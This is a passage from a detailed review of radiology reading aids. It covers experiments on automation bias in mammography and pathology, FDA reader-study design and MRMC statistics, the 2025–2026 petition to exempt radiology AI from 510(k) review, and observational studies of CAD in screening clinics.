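Some programs give a verdict on the whole case instead of only marking a location. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists respond when that verdict is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

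| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied share of suggestions followed | Implied accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

The last two columns are a rough calculation, not a result of the experiment. The calculation is based on the assumption that radiologists follow a fixed share of suggestions, right or wrong, and use their own judgment for the rest. The share followed is then the difference between the two measured figures. Inexperienced readers, for example, would follow 60% of suggestions and be right on their own in about half of the remaining 40%, which gives the 19.8%.

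The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because it compares mammograms with wrong suggestions to mammograms with right ones, and the right suggestions had raised accuracy. Compared with the implied accuracy of inexperienced readers working alone, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points, and right ones raised it by about as much. Over the 40 mammograms, these readers would have been right 62% of the time with the suggestions and 49% alone, even though three suggestions in ten were wrong. The accuracy of very experienced readers would have fallen from 72% to 71%. In this simple model, advice helps whenever it is right more often than the person who receives it.

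These figures will be off if radiologists reject wrong suggestions more often than right ones. A wrong BI-RADS category also does not always lead to a wrong decision, since neighbouring categories can have the same next step. In a similar experiment in Milan, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong AI advice in around a third of cases, close to the rate implied for Dratsch's most experienced group.

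Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. The word "automation" may therefore put too much emphasis on the source of the advice. If the source matters little, then in double reading a first reader's mistake would mislead a second reader who can see it, just as a program's mistake does.

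### Right answers that became wrong

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, a specialist who had been correct alone gave a wrong estimate when the AI's was also wrong. In 29, a specialist who had been wrong alone gave a correct estimate when the AI's was also correct.

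By that count the AI did slightly more harm than good, but it also reduced the specialists' mean error, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. An estimate can become more accurate and still cross the line in the wrong direction. A hospital that uses the number only to decide whether a sample is suitable for the test would care mainly about which side of the line the estimate falls on.

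Not all 38 changes can be attributed to the AI. People who judge the same image twice often disagree with themselves, particularly near a cut-off, and some of those changes will match the AI by chance. In the English mammography experiment, readers changed their recall decision 28% of the time when they reread a case under the other condition. The pathology experiment had no second group of specialists who made both estimates without AI, so we can't tell how many of the 38 changes were ordinary inconsistency.

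Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, with 19 under the countdown and 19 without it. But the estimates involved were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Specialists with more years of experience relied on the AI less, while those who felt more confident during the AI round relied on it more. A reader's confidence in an assisted answer is therefore a poor sign that they have checked it.

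### Exposure and timing

These experiments show how wrong output affects people, but not whether its timing matters, because none of them gave the same wrong output to one group before a first answer and to another group after it. The aneurysm readers saw the marks first, the pathologists saw the AI's figure as they made a fresh estimate, and the readers in the study by Alberdi and colleagues had marks beside them from the moment they wrote anything down. Dratsch and colleagues compared right with wrong suggestions but did not vary when readers saw them.

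The veterinary experiment by Fogliato and colleagues did vary when readers saw the AI's output, but answering first helped only slightly when the AI was wrong, and that difference could be due to chance. The much larger losses in this section support the second-read order only if a first answer would have prevented them. Anchoring would probably protect a reader who had already written down "recall", but not one who searched less carefully because the software would check afterwards.

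### Do the losses carry over to clinics?

Dratsch and colleagues made up the AI's suggestions, so their experiment is open to the common objection that the AI was not real. The objection doesn't apply to the mammography CAD experiments, the aneurysm experiment or the one by Taib and colleagues, which all used the actual mistakes of commercial products. The pathology researchers trained a working model so that its mistakes would also be real. Real mistakes matter because software tends to fail on hard cases, where readers are also unsure and most need a second opinion. Invented mistakes can fall on easy cases, where a competent reader should recognize them.

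The AI error rates in these experiments are unrealistically high. The AI suggestions in Dratsch's study were wrong in 30% of the test cases, and the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers that Taib and colleagues selected. A higher error rate increases the total number of mistakes, but not necessarily the effect of each one. If anything, readers who see an AI fail repeatedly should learn to distrust it, so a program that rarely fails in a clinic might mislead people more when it does.

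The earlier model can convert the measured losses into realistic screening numbers. In that model, for every 10,000 women screened, the middling AI leaves unmarked three cancers that a reader would find alone. If readers miss 20% to 54% of these, as in the table of missed cancers, they lose 0.6 to 1.6 cancers, compared with about four gained from concurrent marks. With the weakest AI, which leaves 12 such cancers unmarked, readers would lose 2.4 to 6.5 and gain fewer than three. Trusting an unmarked mammogram therefore causes a modest loss with good software but can cancel the entire benefit with poor software.

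The effect of the lack of consequences is harder to judge. Careless reading in these experiments harmed no patients, and radiologists may take more care when a patient's treatment depends on them. In the veterinary experiment, early display had less influence on findings that needed urgent care. But clinics bring time pressure, which increased the weight pathologists gave to the AI, and legal worries, which gave the aneurysm readers a reason to accept a false mark. Cancer is also far rarer in screening than in any of these test sets, and readers may look less carefully when they expect to find nothing.

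### Attempts to reduce the damage

Dratsch suggested three remedies, according to RSNA: showing how probable each output is, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions. The first is the easiest to build, but the software that Taib and colleagues used already put a score beside each mark. The scores may have helped readers dismiss false marks, but they could not help with cancers the AI missed, because unmarked areas had no score.

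A display that rates the whole case can avoid this problem. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram* (Hall, 2026) reports a test of a program that sorts mammograms into three zones. One zone marks a positive AI result as reliable, another marks a negative result as reliable, and the third marks cases where the AI is uncertain and radiologists should depend on their own assessment. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with a standard AI score and 95% with the three zones. The negative predictive value, the share of people called normal who really are, rose from 66.4% without AI to 71.1% with the standard score and 94.6% with the three zones.

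These are large gains, but specificity and the AUC did not change significantly, so it is unclear how much better readers became at telling cancer from normal tissue. The case set must also have contained a very high proportion of cancers, because a negative predictive value of 66% means that about a third of the women whom unaided readers called normal had cancer. In ordinary screening, the figure is well under 1%. Above all, the results do not separate out the cases on which the AI was wrong. A cancer that the program wrongly places in the "reliable negative" zone might be even easier to miss than one with no mark, because the reader has an explicit assurance. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that larger reader studies were still needed.

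In one experiment, Hupse and colleagues also found that showing marks only on request worked better than showing them as ordinary prompts. Their measure of accuracy in locating masses rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 when readers could query a location, and did not change with ordinary prompts. This is encouraging, but the figures again combine the software's correct and incorrect output.

Physicians trained to use AI can still be misled by it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. One group's advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases, and that group reasoned less accurately than the other physicians. Since everyone had received the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. Explanations of the AI's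 output may be more useful to less experienced readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that these readers benefited more from explanations in a breast-imaging study, although, according to its headline, AI can make an error more persuasive.

Taib and colleagues instead recommend that software manufacturers set thresholds to miss fewer cancers, as long as the number of marks does not grow, because their readers dismissed many false marks but seldom found cancers the software had failed to mark. That condition is hard to meet, since a lower threshold normally produces more marks. Mammograms with more marks also took longer to read in their experiment, with a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more marks and 25 seconds for those with none. The advice suits experienced readers better than beginners, who dismissed false marks much less easily in the aneurysm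 experiment.

A clinic that can't alter its software can still check how well it performs. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), an editorial on the experiment by Taib and colleagues warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good program may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. The editorial recommends routine local audits. The 2004 experiment supports this recommendation, because several readers thought the software had become more useful when it had gone from missing about a third of the cancers to missing two-thirds.

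## What the FDA asks of a reading aid, and what its tests can show

A company that wants to sell a detection aid for mammograms in the United States has to show that radiologists do better with it. Accurate software is not enough, because radiologists can ignore its correct output or follow its mistakes. In its 2022 guidance, FDA recommends how companies should test the reader and the aid together. The guidance is not binding, and a company may propose another method.

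### The test in outline

The FDA names four things that can affect how well people read with an aid: when the output appears, what the marks look like, how many there are, and whether the reader knows which abnormalities the software looks for. A company should therefore test its product in the order it expects clinics to use it.

For a second-read aid, the company can use a *sequential design*. The reader records an answer without the aid, then immediately sees the aid's marks and answers again in the same session. A concurrent aid needs a *cross-over design* with two sessions. The reader has the aid for half the cases in the first session and for the other half in the second. The FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions. The eight readers in *Dedicated computer-aided detection software for automated 3D breast ultrasound* waited at least eight weeks.

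Studies usually compare readers using the aid with the same readers working unaided. For second-read aids, the FDA also accepts a comparison with double reading by two clinicians, which is closer to the choice some European programmes face.

The FDA recommends the AUC or a similar measure as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity alongside it. Readers should make an explicit decision, such as "recall" or "no recall", so that researchers don't have to derive one from the ratings later by choosing a cut-off. In the experiment with faint artificial masses, the comparison between display orders depended on which cut-off the researchers used.

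Companies should also set their hypotheses, measures and statistical methods before the test begins. A company that could choose afterwards among several measures and types of patient would probably find a favourable result for at least one of them.

Nearly all such tests use case sets with far more disease than a clinic sees. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists each read 360 breast tomosynthesis examinations with and without AI, for a total of 12,960 readings. The set contained 110 cancers. At a screening rate of 60 cancers per 10,000 women, a set with that many cancers would have required about 18,000 examinations and 660,000 readings.

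The FDA allows this enrichment and also lets companies add unusually difficult cases, but it advises against choosing cases according to how the device performs on them. A company that picked cancers its software had marked would measure only the benefit of correct marks. Alberdi and colleagues, by contrast, collected cancers that the software had mostly missed, which suited a study of harm but could not measure the aid's average effect.

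### Why readers and cases both count

Suppose 20 readers look for 100 cancers with and without an aid, and their average sensitivity rises by five percentage points with it. The gain might have been smaller with other readers or other cancers. A multiple-reader, multiple-case (MRMC) analysis accounts for both sources of uncertainty.

To see how, give each reader a score for each cancer: 1 if the reader finds it only with the aid, −1 if only without it, and 0 if the aid makes no difference. The average of all 2,000 scores is the change in sensitivity. Scores vary because the aid helps some readers more than others, because it helps with some cancers more than others, and because of everything else, including chance. With *J* readers and *K* cancers, the variance of the average is

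*V*(reader)/*J* + *V*(case)/*K* + *V*(rest)/(*J* × *K*)

The following example uses invented variances of 0.0025 for readers, 0.04 for cases and 0.1225 for the rest. The reader variance means that readers' true gains have a standard deviation of five points.

| Study | 95% confidence interval around the average gain |
|---|---|
| 20 readers, 100 cancers | ±4.7 points |
| 40 readers, 100 cancers | ±4.4 points |
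| 20 readers, 200 cancers | ±3.7 points |
| 20 readers, 100 cancers, treating all 2,000 scores as unrelated | ±1.8 points |

Doubling the number of readers to 40 hardly helps here, because they all read the same 100 cancers. The last row treats the scores as unrelated, a mistake that MRMC analysis prevents, and this makes the result look more than twice as precise as it is.

With 20 readers and 100 cancers, a gain of five points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 9.7. If researchers repeated the study many times with new readers and new cases of the same kinds, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true average gain. The interval describes only the average. If readers' gains averaged five points with a standard deviation of five, about one reader in six would find fewer cancers with the aid, even though the study showed an overall benefit. The interval also does not account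 for unrepresentative readers or cases.

In a *fully crossed* study, every reader reads every case both with and without the aid. Skilled readers and difficult cases then affect both sides of the comparison, so much of their influence cancels out. One of the two experiments in *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Obuchowski, Meziane and colleagues, 2010) shows how much this helps. In it, 19 readers looked for polyps in colon CT scans from 100 patients. Each average AUC had a standard error of 0.030, but the difference between aided reading and unaided reading in a separate session had a standard error of only 0.009. If the two averages had come from different readers and different patients, the standard error of the difference would have been about 0.042, and matching the crossed study's precision would have taken roughly 25 times as much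 data.

Studies with very few readers can still give imprecise results. The other experiment had 200 chest X-rays but only three radiologists. The AUC rose by 0.013 with the aid, with a confidence interval from −0.091 to 0.116. The interval is wide because three readers give little information about how much radiologists differ.

Reading every case twice is a lot of work for specialists. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* mentions split-plot designs as an alternative, in which each group of readers reads only its share of the cases. The FDA accepts designs that are not fully crossed, though a fully crossed design gives the most statistical power for a given number of cases.

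### When readers know that help is coming

The sequential design is quick and cheap, and it gives precise results because the two answers come from the same person within minutes. But the reader knows during the unaided reading that marks will follow. FDA warns that readers may therefore report too little at first, which would make the aid look better than it is. Readers also get extra time in the aided reading, and a second look might turn up something even without marks.

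To address the first problem, the FDA suggests withholding the marks from a random selection of cases and not telling readers which ones until they have given their unaided answer, so that they can't count on a second chance. This presumably works better the more often the marks are withheld, since a reader who gets them four times out of five can be a little careless and still usually get a second chance.

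Obuchowski and colleagues checked how much this matters by comparing two kinds of unaided reading, one in a separate session and one just before the marks appeared. The colon experiment gave these averages:

| | Unaided, separate session | Unaided, just before the marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by patient | 46.6% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Specificity, by patient | 92.9% | 91.7% | 90.4% |
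| AUC, by patient | 0.711 | 0.716 | 0.727 |

Readers who knew that marks were coming did slightly better. They may have tried to beat the software, or they may just have become readier to report polyps, since their specificity fell as their sensitivity rose. Either way, the aid looked a little less useful in the sequential design, where it raised sensitivity by 3.4 points instead of 5.5. Obuchowski and colleagues concluded that the two designs give similar estimates and that the sequential one could save time and money.

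This does not settle whether people read carelessly when they expect help. In the eye-tracking work that Kunar cites, people who expected help looked at less of the image. Readers in an experiment also know that somebody will score their first answer, which nobody does in a clinic.

The choice of design can also determine whether an aid passes. The AUC was 0.016 higher with the aid than in the separate unaided session, but the interval ran from −0.002 to 0.034, so the improvement was not statistically significant. The same aided readings had an AUC only 0.011 higher than the readings made just before the marks were shown, but this improvement was significant because the sequential design gave a narrower interval, from 0.0003 to 0.022.

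Researchers outside the regulatory process do not always take these precautions. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read each chest X-ray four times, always first without the aid and then with it. The researchers did not randomise the order of the cases or adjust for repeated exposure, so part of any improvement may come from seeing the same X-ray again.

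### Who decides what the right answer is

A reader study also needs a *reference standard*, the answer for each case that counts as correct. It may come from a biopsy, later examinations or a panel of experts. The FDA asks companies to explain how they established it, and advises that the experts who set it should not also be readers in the study.

A study can overstate the benefit of AI if its reference standard shares the AI's mistakes. Suppose a reader is right on 80 of 100 cases alone and, after seeing the AI's answers, changes ten answers, six from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. The true score rises from 80 to 82. Now suppose the experts who set the reference standard had also seen the AI's output and had made two of the same four mistakes. The reader's original answers to those two cases count as wrong and the changed ones as right, so the measured score rises from 78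 to 84, a gain of six points instead of two.

A milder version can occur if the AI learned from the same source of labels that researchers use to score the readers, even if no expert sees the AI's output. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély tested this in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026). They had 51 Hungarian high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI. The X-rays and their labels came from a public collection, and the AI had learned from other images in it. When the students had AI, they answered first and then saw its verdict.

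The students' accuracy, scored against the collection's labels, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with AI, a clearly significant gain. A radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. They placed 23 of the 50 in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with AI, a gain that was not significant in the main analysis.

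That comparison changes both the labels and the set of images. On the same 27 X-rays, the original labels gave a similar, non-significant result, so the smaller gain came mostly from leaving out the doubtful images. Baltay and colleagues therefore also analyzed all 50 X-rays, counting the doubtful ones first as healthy and then as arthritic, and found no significant benefit from AI either way. Under the original labels, seeing the AI's prediction had raised accuracy by 7.7 points on the doubtful X-rays and by 2.5 on the rest. The students seem to have learned from the AI how borderline knees are labeled in this collection, which helps only if those labels are right.

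The three new readers agreed poorly with one another before they discussed the cases, and their grades were on average more severe than those in the collection, so the experiment can't establish which labels were better. Radiologists might also respond differently from students. But the measured benefit of an AI clearly can depend on who supplied the answers, most of all where experts disagree.

### What these studies leave out

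Readers who notice that a test set is full of disease may change how they read. FDA calls this *context bias*, and it is one of the main distortions in these tests. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the researchers expected people who know they are being tested to find more cancers and raise more false alarms than usual. They argued that this would affect aided and unaided reading alike, and might hide some of the benefit of CAD by leaving fewer misses to correct. Their argument is reasonable for cancers missed through oversight, but it is less reassuring about reliance on AI, because a reader who expects a cancer in every third case has little reason to relax when the AI marks nothing.

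Enrichment also makes a positive result far more likely to be correct than it would be in a clinic. The reader in the earlier table has 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In the set of 360 examinations with 110 cancers, about 79% of the women this reader recalled would have cancer, compared with about 5% in ordinary screening.

Rare AI failures hardly affect the overall results. If the software misses 10% of cancers, a test set with 110 cancers contains 11 that it misses. If the lack of a mark lowers readers' sensitivity on those 11 by 20 points, overall sensitivity falls by two points, which a gain on the other 99 can easily hide. Following the advice on choosing cases gives a fair estimate of the average effect, but it leaves too few AI mistakes to show what readers do when the software is wrong. Companies could report those cases separately or run a second test made up of such cases.

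A failure that occurs in none of 360 test cases could still affect up to about 0.8% of cases, or about 80 women in every 10,000.

Reader studies are also too short to show how reliance develops. A reader trains on a few examples and uses the software in one or two sessions, whereas a radiologist in a clinic may use it for years and learn that it is nearly always right.

A study that compares one display order with unaided reading can show that the order helps, but not that it is the best one. A second-read aid and a concurrent aid can both pass without being compared with each other. FDA notes that the cross-over design extends to more than two ways of reading, so it could be used to compare them, but a company with one intended use has little reason to pay for the extra sessions.

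Kunar points out that, in exchange, reader studies let researchers try arrangements that would be unethical with real patients, and spare them the wait to learn which cancers readers missed. One clinical trial of CAD took more than seven years to collect its data.

### From second-read approvals to a rule about readers

The FDA puts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, need *premarket approval*. Most class II devices need *clearance*, known as a 510(k), for which the company must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets any special rules for its type.

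Like the early second-read products for mammograms, the first concurrent-read products for breast ultrasound and tomosynthesis reached the market under the stricter rules for class III devices.

FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved detection aids for mammograms, breast ultrasound, lung nodules on chest X-rays and tooth decay to class II. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, the agency already regulated other detection aids that way and thought the two groups had similar safety records. When asked whether the change covered software that shows marks during the normal review, FDA said it probably did if the software was for one of these uses. Later products of this kind could therefore seek clearance instead of approval.

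Under the lighter process, companies must present test results showing that the device "improves reader performance" in the intended population. The label must describe the intended reading order and the training that users need. The FDA can require a company to state that radiologists should search before they open the marks, but the label does not ensure that they do.

One commenter wanted FDA to require companies to collect data after sale as well, and clinicians to have periodic retraining. FDA declined to require either. In nearly 20 years it had never needed post-sale studies of these products, and in the previous ten it had received no reports of problems with them. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it sounds, because when a radiologist misses a cancer that the software left unmarked, nobody may connect the miss with the software and report it.

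### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, an Australian maker of radiology AI, asked the FDA to exempt some new software for detection, diagnosis and triage from the 510(k) process. According to FDA (2025), a company would qualify under the proposal if it already had clearance for a related product, and it would have to monitor performance after sale and train users. Before granting an exemption, the FDA considers, among other things, whether users would readily notice harmful changes in a device before those changes caused injury.

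In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai argues that American patients are waiting for tools that other countries already use, including programs that check a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings. It puts AI's share of US diagnostic radiology tasks at about 1% and the possible shortage of radiologists at up to 42,000 by 2033. The company also supports making tests of the software alone the main evidence, in place of MRMC studies. It argues that reader studies are expensive and unlike real practice, and that clinicians routinely check the AI's output.

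The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption (RSNA, 2026). It argued that a company's success with one product does not show that its next will work, and that AI failures "may be silent", appearing only as missed findings or late diagnoses. It also thought monitoring after sale was too poorly developed to replace review before sale.

The American College of Radiology (2026) passed on similar worries from its members, who feared that clinics would have to do the checking without payment. It proposed conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, including participation in an independent national registry that tracks how AI performs. But it also suggested that if a device is restricted to people qualified to read the images unaided, tests of reader improvement might matter less and standalone accuracy could replace them.

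The evidence so far does not support that suggestion. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, an accurate program did not reduce radiologists' average error, and in other experiments qualified readers were more likely to miss a cancer when the software had missed it. A standalone test would not have detected either problem.

Standalone tests are still worth having. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), by FDA staff, notes that a computer can run such a test on a very large number of cases. Standalone tests are therefore much better than reader studies at finding rare software failures, though they can't show how readers respond to those failures.

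The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency rejected the claim that radiologists would readily detect harmful changes by looking at the images. The correct diagnosis is often unknown when the reader sees the AI's output, and the patient may already have been harmed by the time it emerges. With a mammogram, a doctor often needs a biopsy to be certain whether a mark is correct.

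The 2004 experiment by Alberdi and colleagues supports the FDA here, because few readers seem to have noticed that the software was missing more cancers than before. Readers can judge a mark they see, but they would notice a rising miss rate only if they learned about the cancers that both they and the software had overlooked.

Both the FDA and Harrison.ai pointed out that, over several years, the agency had put every 510(k) application under one CAD product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or its results. Many of the companies already had a CAD product on the market. The FDA said this showed that experience with one product does not guarantee sound testing of the next, while Harrison.ai took it as a sign that the agency's expectations should be reconsidered. The statistic alone isn't enough to tell who is right, and it would help to know how often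 the holds uncovered a product that worsened readers' performance.

The FDA instead pointed companies to *predetermined change control plans*, which let them make updates without a new application if they specify those updates in advance. RSNA wants these plans to be mandatory, and wants both radiologists and manufacturers to report performance problems to the FDA. Harrison.ai welcomes the plans but says they don't change the evidence required for programs with many findings.

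### AI that drafts the report

In 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough designations to AI programs that draft radiology reports from images. A designation offers a company closer contact with the agency and priority in review, but the company still needs marketing authorisation before it can sell the product. Harrison.ai lists its three designations separately from its nine clearances.

Report-drafting programs don't fit easily into the rules for detection aids. The FDA's 2020 order describes a medical image analyzer as a device that directs attention to parts of an image and does not recommend a diagnosis. A draft report describes the whole image and may well name a disease. If no comparable product is on the market, a company can use the De Novo pathway, which Petrick and colleagues describe as one where the FDA sets the rules for a new type of device when it authorises the first one.

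Those rules would have to define a better report. An AUC measures how well a reader separates two groups of patients, but a chest X-ray report may cover 100 findings, some trivial and some urgent. If the draft made no difference and researchers tested each finding at the usual 5% level, about five would still show a significant change by chance. The FDA already expects companies that make several claims to adjust for this in advance. A company would also need enough cases of rare findings. To collect 50 examples of a finding present in one X-ray in 500, it would have to search about 25,000 X-rays.

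Detection software that misses a nodule leaves it unmarked, but a draft may mislead the radiologist by stating that the lungs are clear. The radiologist then has to notice that the sentence is wrong and delete it. Tests should therefore count the AI errors that readers leave in the final report separately from the correct statements that they remove.

A draft report saves the most time if it appears before the radiologist has written anything, but that is also when it can anchor them most strongly. If it appears after they have finished their own report, it can only serve as a check. A company could test a compromise in which the radiologist lists the main findings before seeing the draft. A three-way cross-over study could compare this with unaided reporting and with showing the draft immediately.

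The reference standard would also need protection. Once radiologists routinely edit AI drafts, their signed reports will contain some of the AI's wording and mistakes. A company that scored the next version of its program against those reports would partly be measuring how well the new version agrees with the old one.

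## Observation of CAD and AI in routine use

Routine use of a reading aid produces far more data than any reader study. The share of American screening mammograms read with CAD rose from 39% in 2004 to 74% in 2008, according to Applied Radiology's *Why CAD is here to stay* (2011). Researchers could therefore compare hundreds of thousands of women screened with and without CAD, with cancer occurring at its ordinary rate. But clinics, radiologists and women were not randomly assigned to CAD, so other differences between the groups may explain the results.

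### CAD in American clinics

AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* describes a study, published in 2007 and led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, of more than 222,000 women screened at 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities began using R2's ImageChecker between 1998 and 2002, and their recall rate then rose from 10.1% to 13.2%. For every 10,000 women screened, there were about 310 more recalls and 29 more biopsies, but only 0.5 more cancers detected.

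Before adopting CAD, the seven facilities had slightly higher specificity than the 36 that never adopted it (90.2% against 89.2%). Afterwards, their specificity fell to 87.2%, below the non-adopters' figure, so regression to the mean does not fully explain the drop. The evidence on missed cancers is much weaker. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about ten.

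Fenton's team then repeated the work on a larger scale, with more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities (MDedge, *CAD software does not improve mammogram accuracy*). CAD was again associated with lower specificity, and sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without it (Yee, 2011, *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*).

Both studies covered film mammograms and early software. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. This time CAD did not lower specificity, but it still did not improve diagnostic accuracy.

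| | Seven facilities, before CAD | Seven facilities, with CAD | Lehman and colleagues, no CAD | Lehman and colleagues, CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Of these, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

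The last row, ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), is the only one where CAD seems to have found more cases. DCIS is an early form of breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. It often appears as calcifications, which CAD programs mark well. Some of these cancers would never have harmed the woman, so finding more of them is a mixed benefit.

The most worrying result comes from 107 radiologists in the later study who read some mammograms with CAD and others without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it. Because the same radiologists read both sets, the difference can't come from better radiologists avoiding CAD. But they read most of their mammograms with CAD, and the 45,990 they read without it would include only about 230 cancers at the average rate. They also tended to use CAD at some sites and not at others, so the patients may have differed. Lehman and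 colleagues urge caution about this result.

### Why the gains did not appear

False marks are the simplest explanation. A radiologist who dismisses marks all day will probably dismiss some correct ones too. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if CAD raised sensitivity by a fifth, it would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to pick out that mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

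*Blinded Comparison of Computer-Aided Detection with Human Second Reading in Screening Mammography* (Georgian-Smith, Moore and colleagues, 2007) covers 6,381 mammograms read in the researchers' own clinic. One radiologist read each mammogram alone and then again with CAD. A second radiologist, who knew the first one's findings but had not seen the CAD marks, then looked for missed cancers. The first readers found 13 cancers unaided and no more with CAD. The second readers found two more, both of which CAD had marked and the first readers had dismissed. Two cancers are too few to show that a colleague is better than software, but the clinic would have found both if somebody else had judged the marks. In the second-read order, the marks are judged by the radiologist who has just decided that the image is normal.

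Radiologists may also have looked at the marks too soon. AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) summarises a 2011 talk by Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago. He thought busy radiologists glanced at the mammogram, looked at the marks and only then did their real reading. That is effectively concurrent reading with an older program that left many cancers unmarked, which is the worst combination by the earlier count of gains and losses.

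These explanations predict different results. If radiologists follow false marks, recalls rise, as they did at the seven facilities. If they ignore the marks, nothing changes, which fits the overall figures of Lehman and colleagues. If they trust unmarked images, sensitivity falls, as it did among the 107 radiologists. All three may have happened in different places. We cannot tell them apart from the clinic records, which do not show when a radiologist opened the marks or what the marks were. Fenton's first study recorded only the months in which each facility used CAD. These studies therefore measure the second-read order as clinics practised it, which may differ greatly from what the product label required.

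Confounding could also hide a benefit of CAD or make it appear harmful. In Lehman and colleagues' data, 83% of mammograms read with CAD came from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for race and ethnicity, age, and time since the last mammogram, but could not rule out that radiologists had used CAD more often on difficult images. Random assignment deals with such differences better, as in *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women.

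### The case for CAD

Nishikawa's main objection was that the number of cancers found is the wrong measure. Suppose 100 new cancers appear each year, and radiologists miss 20 of them but find those 20 a year later. They then find 100 cancers every year (80 new and 20 left over). If CAD halves the misses, they find 110 in its first year (90 new and 20 left over) and 100 in every later year (90 new and 10 left over). With CAD, radiologists find ten of each year's new cancers one year earlier, which is the purpose of screening, but after the first year the total is the same as it was without CAD.

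This is a good reason not to read much into the unchanged detection rates, but it assumes that missed cancers cause no symptoms before the next screening. Some do, and if CAD caught those cancers, the number found at screening would stay higher. The argument also does not explain the extra recalls and biopsies.

Sensitivity is also hard to measure from clinic records, which count only the missed cancers that come to light within a year. In the earlier example, a reader finds 48 of 60 cancers alone and 51 with second-read marks, so true sensitivity rises from 80% to 85%. If half of the missed cancers come to light in time, the records will show a rise from 89% to 92%. If the three extra cancers are all slow-growing and would have stayed hidden, the recorded rise is less than one point. Observational studies can therefore miss much of a real gain, but this does not explain why sensitivity was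 lower with CAD among the 107 radiologists.

Nishikawa preferred studies in which radiologists record an answer before and after seeing the marks. Across seven of these, CAD raised the number of cancers found by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. For a clinic that recalls 1,000 women and finds 50 cancers, that means about 124 more recalls and five more cancers, far fewer extra recalls per extra cancer than at Fenton's seven facilities. But as described earlier, radiologists who expect marks may search carelessly at first, which makes CAD look more helpful than it is. Nishikawa acknowledged this, and pointed out that they may also search more carefully than usual when colleagues will read the results. Studies that compare clinics before and after they adopt CAD include the effect of a careless first search, which may partly explain why they found gains of less than 2%.

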